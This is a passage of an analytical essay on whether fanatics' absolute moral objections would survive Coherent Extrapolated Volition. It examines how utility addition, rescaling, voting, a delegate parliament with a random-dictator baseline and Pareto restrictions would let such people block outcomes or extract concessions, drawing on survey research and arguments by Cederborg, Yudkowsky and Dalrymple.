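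The desire for eternal punishment does not seem to require religious belief. Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, yet the British results were similar to Pakistan's and the Chinese results were among the highest. Many people also believe in hell without wanting to create one. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports on a survey of more than 3,000 American adults, nearly 57% of whom called hell a literal place of eternal punishment for some people. That is at least four times the share of Americans who gave all three answers in the other survey, although the two samples are not directly comparable.

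Participants who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25, so sadism accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers about creating hell. The correlations with measures of fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. Most of the variation therefore comes from other sources, which may include beliefs about what people deserve, passing anger and careless answers.

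Neither survey asked whether an AI that spares heretics would be worse than no AI. Unlike Bob, a person who wants to create hell could still welcome a lenient AI that cured his diseases.

### Do people mean it when they say "never"?

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. Someone might say, for instance, that nobody should destroy a natural forest whatever the benefits. Baron and Spranca proposed that these values come from rules about actions rather than judgments about results. A person with such a value cares about whether they take part in the destruction, as well as how much forest remains.

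In experiments, people who refused to trade a value also tended to be less sensitive to quantity, so destroying one forest could seem as bad to them as destroying several. They often thought it mattered who did the destroying. They also tended to become angry at the idea of a trade, and sometimes denied that one was necessary. Bob has some of the same attitudes, especially the concern about who acts.

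*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports experiments that tested how firmly people hold these values by asking them to think of counterexamples. For example, a person who says that no benefit could justify destroying any forest might imagine a few trees between a doctor and a dying child. After this exercise, people were less likely to treat their values as absolute. They were also more willing to make a trade when the harm was small or unlikely compared with the benefit.

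Many people who say "never" therefore seem to mean "not in any case I have thought of". Faster thinking in CEV should help them notice the exceptions, which is probably the best experimental reason to expect some absolute objections to become finite. But Baron and Leshner studied ordinary participants who had probably spent little time on the question. Someone who has thought about heresy every day for forty years may already have considered and rejected the counterexamples.

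Material offers can also make such people less flexible. Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about possible peace deals. For example, some settlers considered a deal in which Israel gave up land, while others considered the same deal with an added material benefit for Israel. A third version added a concession in which the Palestinians gave up a claim sacred to them.

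Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, adding the material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. Offering Bob more cake in exchange for Dave's freedom could therefore insult Bob and harden his opposition. He might respond better if Dave gave up something sacred to Dave.

The participants were reacting to proposals from an enemy, and people may angrily reject an offer they would accept after calm reflection. CEV would try to find out what Bob wants without bargaining with him face to face. The experiment is therefore a warning about negotiation, but it does not show that a sacred value would survive extrapolation.

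*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives an example of a sacred value that some people abandoned and others kept. Imperial Japan's government treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace and continued the war after its navy and air force had effectively been destroyed. It surrendered after terrible losses and a second atomic bomb. A few Japanese soldiers held out for decades after the war, even though almost everyone around them had changed course.

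### How far information changes opinions

Political scientists have tried to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. Larry Bartels called the results "enlightened preferences". The method starts with a survey that measures people's opinions, their knowledge of politics and characteristics such as income and religion. A simple version fits this equation:

support = *a* + *b*K + *c*X + *d*KX

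Here K is a person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and X is 1 if the person is devout and 0 if not. The last term allows knowledge to affect devout people differently. The researcher then sets K to 1 for everyone and calculates what they would think if they were fully informed but otherwise unchanged.

Suppose that support for harsh punishment falls from 50% among the least informed non-devout people to 20% among the best informed. Among devout people, it falls from 60% to 50%. If half the population is devout and everyone has a knowledge score of 0.5, current support is 45%. With full information, the method predicts 35% overall, but support among devout people falls only from 55% to 50%.

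Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied a method of this kind to six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that the average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

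Scott Althaus (1998) extended the method to opinions about policy in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*. The fully informed public he estimated was generally more liberal than the actual public on social questions but more conservative about the size of government, and its members still did not all agree.

The method compares knowledgeable people with ignorant people, so it does not test whether teaching someone changes their views. Well-informed people may also be more curious or have friends who discuss politics, and those differences could affect their opinions. If knowledgeable devout people are less punitive because gentle people read more, teaching a punitive devout person more would not necessarily make them gentler.

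People learn from taking part in deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of the public receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. The organisers ask participants the same survey questions before and after.

*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes a British poll held in Manchester in 1994, in which about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This is a large change for one weekend, but it is a change in belief about whether prison works, which would matter more to someone who supports prison because it reduces crime than to someone who supports it because offenders deserve it.

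*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a finding that around 20% of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. It also reports that 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. In the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, over half of Iranians and over 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science.

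People who give these answers may learn little from a briefing or a weekend of discussion. CEV could correct their beliefs without having to persuade them, but their answers may reflect a second-order desire as well as stubbornness. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that many fanatics wish to be more devout and unwavering rather than more open-minded. If so, making them more like the people they wish to be would conflict with making them better informed. The essay supports this with historical examples, not experiments on how fanatics change.

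### What training and reflection leave unchanged

Marcello objected to Yudkowsky that the order in which Bob hears arguments might determine what he concludes. Philosophers are useful for testing whether reflection removes this problem, because they have practised thinking carefully about moral arguments.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of two well-known puzzles. In trolley problems, a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one, for example by diverting the trolley or pushing someone in front of it. In the other, people choose between a certain result and a gamble when responding to a deadly disease. If 600 people are at risk, a programme that saves 200 is the same as one under which 400 die, but people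 tend to like it better when the description mentions the lives saved.

The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order of the trolley cases and the wording of the disease case, no less than the other academics' answers did. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion about them.

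Bob's confidence in his own stability is therefore weak evidence that he is stable. If the order of two short stories affects even experts with settled opinions, much larger accidents of timing could affect the outcome of a simulated education lasting many years. However, reflecting on an artificial puzzle for a few minutes is very different from thinking for years about a conviction that governs someone's life. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test whether more time, better memory or the ability to hear the arguments in every possible order would remove the order effects.

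Language models may eventually make such tests easier. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a long social survey as each person would. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later. The model was 85% as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them.

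This is a simulation of what people think now. A researcher could also ask the model what Bob would say after a thousand years of study, but nobody could check the answer. A more modest test is to predict, before a deliberative poll takes place, how each participant's views will change. Success would show that the model can predict the effects of a weekend's learning, which is much less than idealised extrapolation requires.

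People whose objections survive extrapolation would be hard to study if they were rare, even with a perfect simulation of each participant. Suppose researchers extrapolated the preferences of 1,000 randomly chosen people and found nobody who still shared Bob's objection. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95% confident that such people make up less than about 3 in 1,000 of the population. In a world of 8 billion people, there could still be up to about 24 million of them, and any one of them could block the result under a procedure that gives everyone a veto.

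## Infinite opposition, and what adding, voting and bargaining do with it

Taken literally, the critic's phrase "negative infinity" means that Bob's utility for a lenient AI is −∞. Adding any finite benefit to −∞ still gives −∞.

Philosophers more often describe absolute preferences as lexical priorities. Bob then gives every outcome two scores, one for morality and one for everything else. He compares the moral scores first and uses the other score only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share a first letter. If a lenient AI that cures every disease scores (−1, 1,000,000) and having no AI scores (0, 0), Bob prefers no AI. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds such priorities in many moral theories. Kant thought that nobody may break a promise, whatever the benefit, and Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin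 worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

Or Bob's opposition may simply be very strong. A utility of minus one trillion is enormous, but enough good elsewhere could outweigh it.

Cederborg's description fits more than one of these readings. He gave Bob the concept of a "Dark Future", in which bad people have won the power to choose humanity's path, and said that Bob might prefer to see the world burn. Left to himself, though, Bob would not consider whether the world burned relevant to the choice. That sounds like lexical priority, but Cederborg's argument depends only on Bob's ranking, which utilities of 10 for a punishing AI, 0 for no AI and −1 for a lenient AI would also produce.

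### The continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a condition, called continuity, that rules out infinitely bad outcomes. For any outcomes A, B and C, if A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability *p* at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*.

Let A be a world without the AI in which Bob receives a cake worth 10 to him, B the same world without the cake, worth 0, and C a world with a lenient AI, worth −100. A gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p* is as good as B when 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 0, which makes *p* about 0.909. If the lenient AI is worth minus one trillion, *p* has to be much closer to 1, but such a *p* still exists. Bob would then risk a lenient AI for a cake if the chance of getting the AI were below about one in 100 billion.

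With a utility of −∞ there is no such *p*. The gamble is worth −∞ for every *p* below 1 and 10 when *p* equals 1, so it is never worth 0. Lexical priority also violates continuity. Any chance of a lenient AI gives the gamble a negative moral score, so Bob rejects it. When there is no such chance, he prefers the gamble because of the cake.

Violating continuity does not obviously make Bob irrational. He can have lexical priorities and still rank every pair of gambles without his preferences forming a cycle. Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that many people think nobody should risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities. The usual reply is that people who say this still take such risks, for example when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper.

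Although both −∞ and lexical priority violate continuity, they lead to different choices. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would each cure the disease, but they have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If death has a utility of −∞, each drug has an expected utility of −∞, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. Under lexical priority, deaths have their own score, which is −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 for the three drugs, so the doctor picks the safest. If Bob gave a lenient AI a utility of −∞, he would likewise see no difference between a plan that makes one almost certain and a plan that makes one almost impossible. Bob clearly would see a difference, so lexical priority is the better model of an absolute objection.

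Someone can refuse every bribe and still have only a finite objection. Smith describes a scale on which one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death with a utility of −2 is worse than any number of headaches, although every figure is finite. As a moral theory, this has the drawback of counting one person's headache for less than another's, but it is a realistic description of someone's appetite. If Bob's first cake is worth 10 to him and each further cake is worth half as much as the one before, all the cake in the universe is worth less than 20 to him, which cannot make up for a loss of 100 from a lenient AI. A gamble can still reveal that his objection is finite, because he would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lenient AI in return for a single cake, which has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89.

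### Does Bob have a price?

The critic argued that Bob's opposition cannot be infinite, because Bob would accept the existence of an AI that does nothing in exchange for the torture of some heretics. An idle AI tortures nobody, so Bob must be able to tolerate at least one kind of non-torturing AI.

This is a good argument against a utility of −∞, provided the torture has only finite value for Bob. If the idle AI is worth −∞ and the torture 50, the deal is still worth −∞ and he should refuse it. He could accept if the torture were worth +∞, but then the deal would be worth −∞ + ∞, which is undefined.

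The argument fails against lexical priority, because the idle AI and the torture both affect Bob's moral score. Suppose the AI changes that score by −1 and the torture by +3. The deal scores (2, 0), which beats (0, 0), so Bob accepts. He would still refuse an idle AI that came with any amount of cake, because −1 is lower than 0 whatever the second score is. Similarly, a mother might refuse to put one of her children in danger for any sum of money, but readily do it to save two others. We can learn from her choice how she weighs her children against each other, but not how much money she would accept for endangering one.

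Bob's willingness to accept a trade within the same good therefore does not show that his opposition is finite. The critic would need to show that Bob would accept a trade involving some other good, such as cake or years of life, or a gamble like the one about continuity.

It is also doubtful that Bob would take the deal, because he calls an AI unethical if it fails even once. If nine heretics suffer and Dave goes free, the AI has still failed in its duty towards Dave, and torturing the other nine may not make up for that. If the deal covers every heretic, the idle AI has arguably neglected nothing. Bob would then accept because the deal removes what he objects to, so his acceptance would not show that he would tolerate an unethical AI in exchange for something else.

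### Absolute priorities under risk

Absolute priorities are easiest to follow when everyone knows what will happen. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) described a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows for sure whether he is starting the avalanche on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person has to decide how sure they must be of the skier's guilt before shooting him.

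Huemer considers three possible answers and finds a problem with each:

- *No risk is acceptable.* Nearly every action has some chance of breaking an absolute rule. A person who may never break a promise might have made one years ago and forgotten it, so he could never do anything.
- *Any risk short of certainty is acceptable.* Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply.
- *Risks below some threshold are acceptable.* Suppose the threshold is 1%. Two independent actions that each carry a 0.9% risk are both permissible, but doing both carries a risk of about 1.8%, which is forbidden.

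Criminal trials illustrate the difficulty. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that demands certainty can never convict anyone. If it accepts less, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people over thousands of trials, and the officials who set it up know this in advance.

Defenders of absolute rules have tried to restrict them to features that an agent can be certain about. One version forbids only intentional harm, because a pilot may not know whether his bomb will kill civilians but surely knows whether he is trying to kill them. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubted this, since people may have unconscious intentions. A similar restriction would not remove all the uncertainty from Bob's rule. He cares about how an AI treats its duty, and engineers might be able to inspect its goals, but the AI could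 sincerely intend to punish every heretic and still be unsure who is one.

Martin Smith keeps the separate scores and lets people ignore some risks, following an idea of the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. To stop ignorable risks from adding up, Smith judges them by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. If two accidents would each be extremely abnormal, it would also be extremely abnormal for either to happen, whereas their probabilities add up. If Bob reasoned this way, he could buy bread from Dave without worrying that the money might one day pay for a lenient AI.

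### Whether the problem of risk affects extrapolated people

These problems remain under CEV, even though extrapolated people are so well informed. In Arbital's description, they know only what the AI knows, and the AI will not know everything. If the AI can only estimate whether a plan will succeed, the extrapolated Bob will also have only an estimate.

Even if the extrapolated Bob knew every outcome, the AI would have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Bob's ranking of guaranteed outcomes would not show how much risk of a lenient AI he would accept to get something else, so the AI would also have to extrapolate his attitude to gambles. It could then tell whether his opposition was absolute or only very strong.

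An AI could act on a lexical preference without contradiction. If it is 95% sure that Dave is a heretic, and Bob thinks sparing a heretic is exactly as bad as punishing an innocent person, then sparing Dave has a moral score of −0.95 and punishing him has a score of −0.05. Within the moral score, Bob weighs risks in the ordinary way. But the second score only breaks ties, and it almost never matters because two actions almost never carry exactly the same moral risk. Bob would, for example, give up a cure for every disease to reduce the chance of a lenient AI from two in a billion to one in a billion.

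A determined fanatic could accept that consequence, so the problem of risk does not prove that absolute preferences are impossible or that reflection must remove them, but it does make them less likely in actual people. Bob has presumably spent much of his time on things other than preventing a lenient AI, so an AI that studied his life would find that he often took small moral risks for ordinary pleasures. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, too, people who claimed absolute values were more willing to trade them when the harm was unlikely.

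A huge finite number can cause much the same problem as infinity. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) discusses a principle he calls Negative Fanaticism, which holds that for any finite loss and any probability, however small, some larger finite loss is so bad that accepting the smaller loss for certain is better than taking that chance of the larger one. If a lenient AI is worth minus one trillion to Bob, even a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth −1,000,000, far more than a cake could offset.

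A designer could limit this by capping how good or bad anything can be, or by treating very small probabilities as zero. But either rule would sometimes mean refusing an offer that seems excellent. For example, someone guaranteed 1,000 happy lives might be offered vastly more lives at a very slightly lower probability, and then a long series of further offers on similar terms. Each looks excellent, but accepting them all leaves almost no chance of an astronomical number of lives, so avoiding that outcome requires refusing one of them. Russell does not find the main arguments for fanaticism persuasive, but says he does not know whether it is true.

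### Adding up everyone's utilities

Any opposition that remains after extrapolation goes into the rule for combining preferences, and the simplest rule is to add everyone's utilities. A hypothetical village of Bob, Dave and eighteen neighbours can have no AI, a lenient AI or an AI that punishes Dave. Either AI would help the neighbours, but they would dislike seeing Dave suffer. The utilities are invented.

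| | No AI | Lenient AI | Punishing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0 | −100 | +10 |
| Dave | 0 | +10 | −100 |
| Each of 18 neighbours | 0 | +10 | +4 |
| Total | 0 | +90 | −18 |

The lenient AI wins because the others' gains outweigh Bob's −100. If Bob valued it below −190, having no AI would win. In a world of eight billion people who each gained 10, he would have to value it below about −80 billion for that to happen. If he valued it at minus one trillion, he would decide the outcome for everyone, even though his utility is finite.

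Now suppose Bob gives the lenient AI −∞ and leaves his other figures unchanged. Its total becomes −∞, and having no AI wins with 0 against the punishing AI's −18. Bob's −∞ only eliminates the lenient AI, and everyone's finite figures decide between the remaining options. If each neighbour had valued the punishing AI at 6 instead of 4, it would have won with +18.

Someone else might consider every world with an unpunished heretic infinitely bad, whether or not it contains an AI. If he took Bob's place, no AI and the lenient AI would both total −∞, and the punishing AI would win with −18, as it would with any finite total. Under plain addition, one such person in eight billion would be enough to have Dave tortured. Cederborg's Bob is different, because he prefers no AI to a lenient one.

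Dave could respond by giving his own torture −∞. All three totals would then be −∞, so addition would no longer rank the options. The AI could not break the tie by asking the neighbours, because adding their finite figures to −∞ still gives −∞.

Lexical scores avoid this breakdown. Suppose the hostile man gives a moral score of −1 to both the option of no AI and the lenient AI, Dave gives −1 to the punishing AI, and everyone else gives 0 to all three. Each option then has a moral total of −1, and the neighbours' ordinary preferences break the tie in favour of the lenient AI. But if two hostile men face one Dave, the totals are −2 for no AI, −2 for the lenient AI and −1 for the punishing AI. The punishing AI then wins and Dave is tortured, even if there are eighteen billion neighbours.

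### Giving everyone the same range

Adding utilities also requires a common unit. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand would not change any of his choices, so his choices alone cannot determine how large his numbers should be relative to Dave's. One solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1.

In the village, Bob's figures become 0 for the lenient AI, 0.91 for no AI and 1 for the punishing AI. Dave's are 1 for the lenient AI, 0.91 for no AI and 0 for the punishing AI. Each neighbour gives 1 to the lenient AI, 0 to no AI and 0.4 to the punishing AI. The lenient AI wins with 19 points, against 8.2 for the punishing AI and 1.8 for no AI.

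Making Bob's opposition stronger now has almost no effect. As his original −100 falls towards −∞, his rescaled figure for no AI rises from 0.91 towards 1, and the one for the lenient AI stays at 0. He has the same share of influence as everyone else.

Dave also has only one share, though his torture is at stake. Suppose eight of the twenty villagers, including Bob, share Bob's view, which leaves Dave and eleven neighbours. The punishing AI now gets 8 + 11 × 0.4 = 12.4 points, and the lenient AI gets 1 + 11 = 12. With equal ranges, a minority of eight can therefore have Dave tortured, although a single fanatic cannot.

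The choice of scale matters a great deal. Cederborg's 2025 essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, under which the exchange about Bob took place, considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance (spread around their average) instead of the same range. Cederborg imagines a man who wants one exact successor AI and considers every other possibility equally worthless. Nearly all his utilities are identical, so their variance is tiny, and rescaling enlarges the one difference he cares about.

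With *n* options, the gap between the man's favourite and everything else becomes about √*n* after rescaling. For someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the gap between good and bad options is 2. With a million options, the man's gap is about 1,000, so he can outvote nearly 500 ordinary people who consider his favourite one of the bad options. To outvote eight billion, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is far fewer than the number of AIs a superintelligence could design. His preference is finite and need not be strong, because his power comes from being indifferent between all the other options.

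### Voting and the 2004 rule

A simple vote ignores how strong people's preferences are. In the village, nineteen of twenty people prefer the lenient AI to each of the other options, so it wins whether Bob's opposition is mild or infinite. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires that any option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote wins.

Cederborg objects that such rules ignore Dave's strength of feeling too. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be quite nice to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, an AI that follows the criterion has to hurt them. Ordinary politics offers some protection because a majority that barely cares will not risk a civil war, but a majority with a superintelligence on its side would risk nothing.

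The 2004 version of CEV was meant to do better by giving weight to the strength and clarity of preferences. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a made-up one could multiply the share of people who hold a preference by its strength, from 0 to 10, and its clarity, from 0 to 1. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might score 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a strong, clear one held by 10% might score 0.1 × 9 × 1 = 0.9, enough to counter the larger group.

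Under this formula, Bob scores at most 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5. The other nineteen villagers score 0.95 × 5 × 0.8 = 3.8 if they want the lenient AI fairly strongly and fairly clearly. The scale stops at 10 because Yudkowsky measured strength by emotion and settled philosophy, and a human brain can feel only a limited amount of emotion. An "infinite" objection would count as the strongest objection a person can have. If a designer used an unlimited scale, Bob could win, as he does under plain addition.

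Bob and Dave are both saying no, but Yudkowsky's rule that "no" needs less support than "yes" favours narrow objections, so it gives Dave's much more force than Bob's. Dave objects to futures in which an AI tortures him, and the neighbours can have almost everything they want without him being tortured. Bob objects to every future in which a powerful AI spares heretics, including nearly all the futures his neighbours want. His wish for a punishing AI is a "yes" to something specific, so it needs strong agreement, which he does not have.

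How much this protects Dave depends on the missing formula. Arbital uses the same principle to reassure vegans and animal-rights activists. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them anything else, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But a rule that measures only strength and clarity would give the same weight to a minority that strongly wanted cruelty, if the majority felt weakly about it, so Dave is safer when his neighbours care what happens to him.

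### The parliament of delegates

Arbital mentions a more specific way to let people concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2009 to help someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct. That person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person treats the actions they settle on as morally permissible. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). For CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories.

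The delegates must bargain as if one vote, drawn at random, will decide the outcome. The draw never takes place, but the delegates' belief in it is meant to prevent a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Suppose eleven villagers want music all night and nine badly need sleep. Under majority rule, the eleven have no reason to compromise. But if they believe there is a 9-in-20 chance of no music at all, they will agree to stop at ten o'clock.

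Under this assumption, called the random-dictator baseline, each delegate expects that if talks fail, one participant picked by lot will decide everything. In a 2023 post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argued that this baseline gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He assumed that every delegate represents a person perfectly, so the problem does not come from mistakes in extrapolation. He also had the delegates hold a single vote on which successor AI to build, because separate votes on separate questions can lead the parliament to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

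The argument starts with a tiny group of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. It then goes as follows:

1. The fanatics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment have some chance of bringing it about, so they will cast those votes unless they receive a better offer.
2. The heretics' delegates believe the same, and are terrified of that chance.
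3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a near-certainty of a lesser one.
4. Most heretics would also prefer the certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, so their delegates agree to vote for it.

The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, because it only has to be much better than the worst thing a superintelligence could think of. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. Every delegate would have followed the rules and got the best available deal for the person he represents. A delegate whose fanatic wants only minor harm can ask for only minor concessions, so the procedure gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most harm.

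Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He imagined that 1% of people would genuinely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. Let nothing be worth 0, Heaven 1 and Hell −100. If one person picked at random decides everything, each of the other 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

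This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything they hoped for to avoid the lottery. The 1% could demand every resource in the universe in return for leaving the others alone. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason to abandon the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

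More generally, if a fraction *f* of people want Hell for the others, and Hell is *k* times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery is worth 1 − *f*(1 + *k*) to the rest.

| Share who want Hell for others | Value of the lottery to the rest, if *k* = 100 | Most they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.899 | About a tenth of Heaven |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | About half |
| 1% | −0.01 | All of it |

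These figures are the most that the majority would concede. The actual concession also depends on the least the fanatics would accept and on how the delegates divide the gains from a deal. Fanatics who like palaces as well as punishment might settle for palaces, but those with a lexical preference for punishment would make a deal only in exchange for punishment, which makes them more dangerous to bargain with.

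One commenter on LessWrong thought the problem unlikely to matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and because *k* may be small. Animals evolved to suffer more intensely than they enjoy, but a superintelligence could design minds for which the best experiences are as good as the worst are bad. With *k* = 1, a hostile 1% could extract only 2% of Heaven. This helps if the designer wants those minds to be happy, but a fanatic picked to decide everything would design them to suffer, and Cederborg's example relies on this. The rarity of fanatics gives better protection, because a single fanatic among eight billion people could extract everything only if *k* were about eight billion, though it is hard to rule that out with a superintelligence.

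This argument does not require an infinite preference. The fanatics gain power from how much the others fear Hell and from their own willingness to create it. The strength of their hatred does not appear in the formula, so if extrapolation made their infinite hatred finite but left their wish to carry out the punishment, they would have the same threat as before.

The original Bob, by contrast, does badly in the parliament. He would punish only Dave. If the village drew lots, Bob would have a 1-in-20 chance of choosing the punishing AI, and otherwise the lenient AI would win. Each neighbour can expect 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, barely less than the 10 they would get if the lenient AI were certain to win, so they have little reason to offer Bob anything. Dave can expect 4.5 instead of 10 and might offer something. Bob can expect 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, which makes him more desperate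 for a deal than anyone else, and he would concede even more if he opposed the lenient AI more strongly.

He becomes powerful if he decides that all nineteen others are heretics and wants to put them in a hell worth −1,000 to each. The lottery then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 for each of them, so they would rather have no AI at all.

Dropping the imaginary lottery would remove this threat, but it would also again let a 51% majority do whatever it likes to everyone else. Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI.

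## Requiring that no one be made worse off

Under the random-dictator baseline, fanatics gain power because one of them might win the imaginary draw and order the AI to torture everyone else. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, suggested letting the winner choose only among Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and no one worse off, by each person's own preferences. His baseline for comparison was a world with no superintelligence.

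Dalrymple explained this in a comment under his post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). The last problem on the list is ethical. He thought that people who plan to change the world with a powerful AI must come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for every citizen. His practical reason was that engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals. He proposed a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would expect if talks failed.

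Cederborg replied with his argument that a few fanatics would dominate such talks. Dalrymple answered that the winner of the draw would decide only which Pareto improvement to carry out. Hurting heretics is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves them worse off than they would be without a superintelligence, so Dave would not be punished even if Bob won the draw.

In Yudkowsky's example of the 1% who want Hell for everyone else, the worst a hostile winner could now do is leave the others with nothing, which is worth 0 to them. If Heaven is worth 1, each of the others could expect 0.99 from the lottery instead of −0.01, so the fanatics could extract at most a hundredth of Heaven's value. This assumes that the fanatics do not mind other people enjoying Heaven. If they do, Heaven for the others might not be a Pareto improvement either.

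Dalrymple's own plan was more modest than CEV. It would confine powerful AI to preventing catastrophes and a few limited tasks, giving humanity time to work on harder problems like CEV. The exchange about Bob concerns the effect of adding Dalrymple's restriction to the parliamentary version of CEV.

### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

The critic of the Bob example thought that Pareto improvements should usually exist, even among people who dislike each other. In his example of the twenty cakes, the fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes one of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and each of the nine heretics gets one, he is 2 better off (11 minus 9) and each heretic is 1 better off. The critic admitted that this split was not especially fair, but thought it was better than what the parliament would produce without the restriction.

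The split happens to equal what each person could expect from the restricted lottery. A fanatic who won the draw would take all twenty cakes, leaving the heretics where they started. A heretic who won could take at most ten, because every cake he took would make the fanatic worse off and he would need the other ten to compensate him. With ten people in the draw, the fanatic can expect 0.1 × 20 = 2 cakes and each heretic can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1.

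The fanatic still benefits from his hostility. If he dislikes each cake a heretic gets *k* times as much as he likes one of his own, the heretics can have at most 20/(1 + *k*) cakes between them. That is ten cakes if *k* is 1, five if *k* is 3 and one if *k* is 19. Cederborg expected that in any group small enough for a Pareto improvement to exist, the people with the most influence would be those who resemble Bob but whom the AI can only just bribe.

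Yet the fanatic cannot block everything, however large *k* is. Even if no amount of cake could compensate him for a heretic getting a crumb, the AI could give him all twenty cakes and leave the heretics alone, which would make him better off without making them worse off.

### Adding Bob

Bob can block everything because he objects to the AI itself, whoever gets the cake. Any powerful AI leaves Dave worse off than under the baseline if it punishes him and Bob worse off if it doesn't, so no Pareto improvement exists.

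When the village added up utilities, the neighbours' gains from the lenient AI outweighed Bob's loss. Under the Pareto restriction, those gains cannot make up for his loss. A loss of 0.01 rules out the lenient AI just as a loss of 100 does, so Bob does not need an infinite utility. If everything the AI could offer him is worth less than 20 to him, an objection worth −20 is enough, provided that no offer outranks the baseline for him.

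Dave must be equally stubborn. If he would accept a small fine in return for a cure for his illness, and Bob considered the fine sufficient punishment, an AI that fined and cured Dave would leave both men better off. Cederborg noted that Dave's objection may rest entirely on moral principle, and many people would refuse on principle to pay a fine for their religion.

Earlier, under Dalrymple's post, Cederborg had described a slightly different Bob and Dave. That Bob considered half of humanity heretics, and that Dave was an altruist who wanted people to have the best lives possible on average. If the AI counted only these two men's preferences, it could find Pareto improvements, but they would be terrible for heretics. For example, it could improve five people's lives by 30 each and make five heretics' lives worse by 20 each. Dave would accept this because the average would rise by 5, and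 Bob would get the punishments he wanted. The restriction therefore protects only people whose preferences the AI takes into account.

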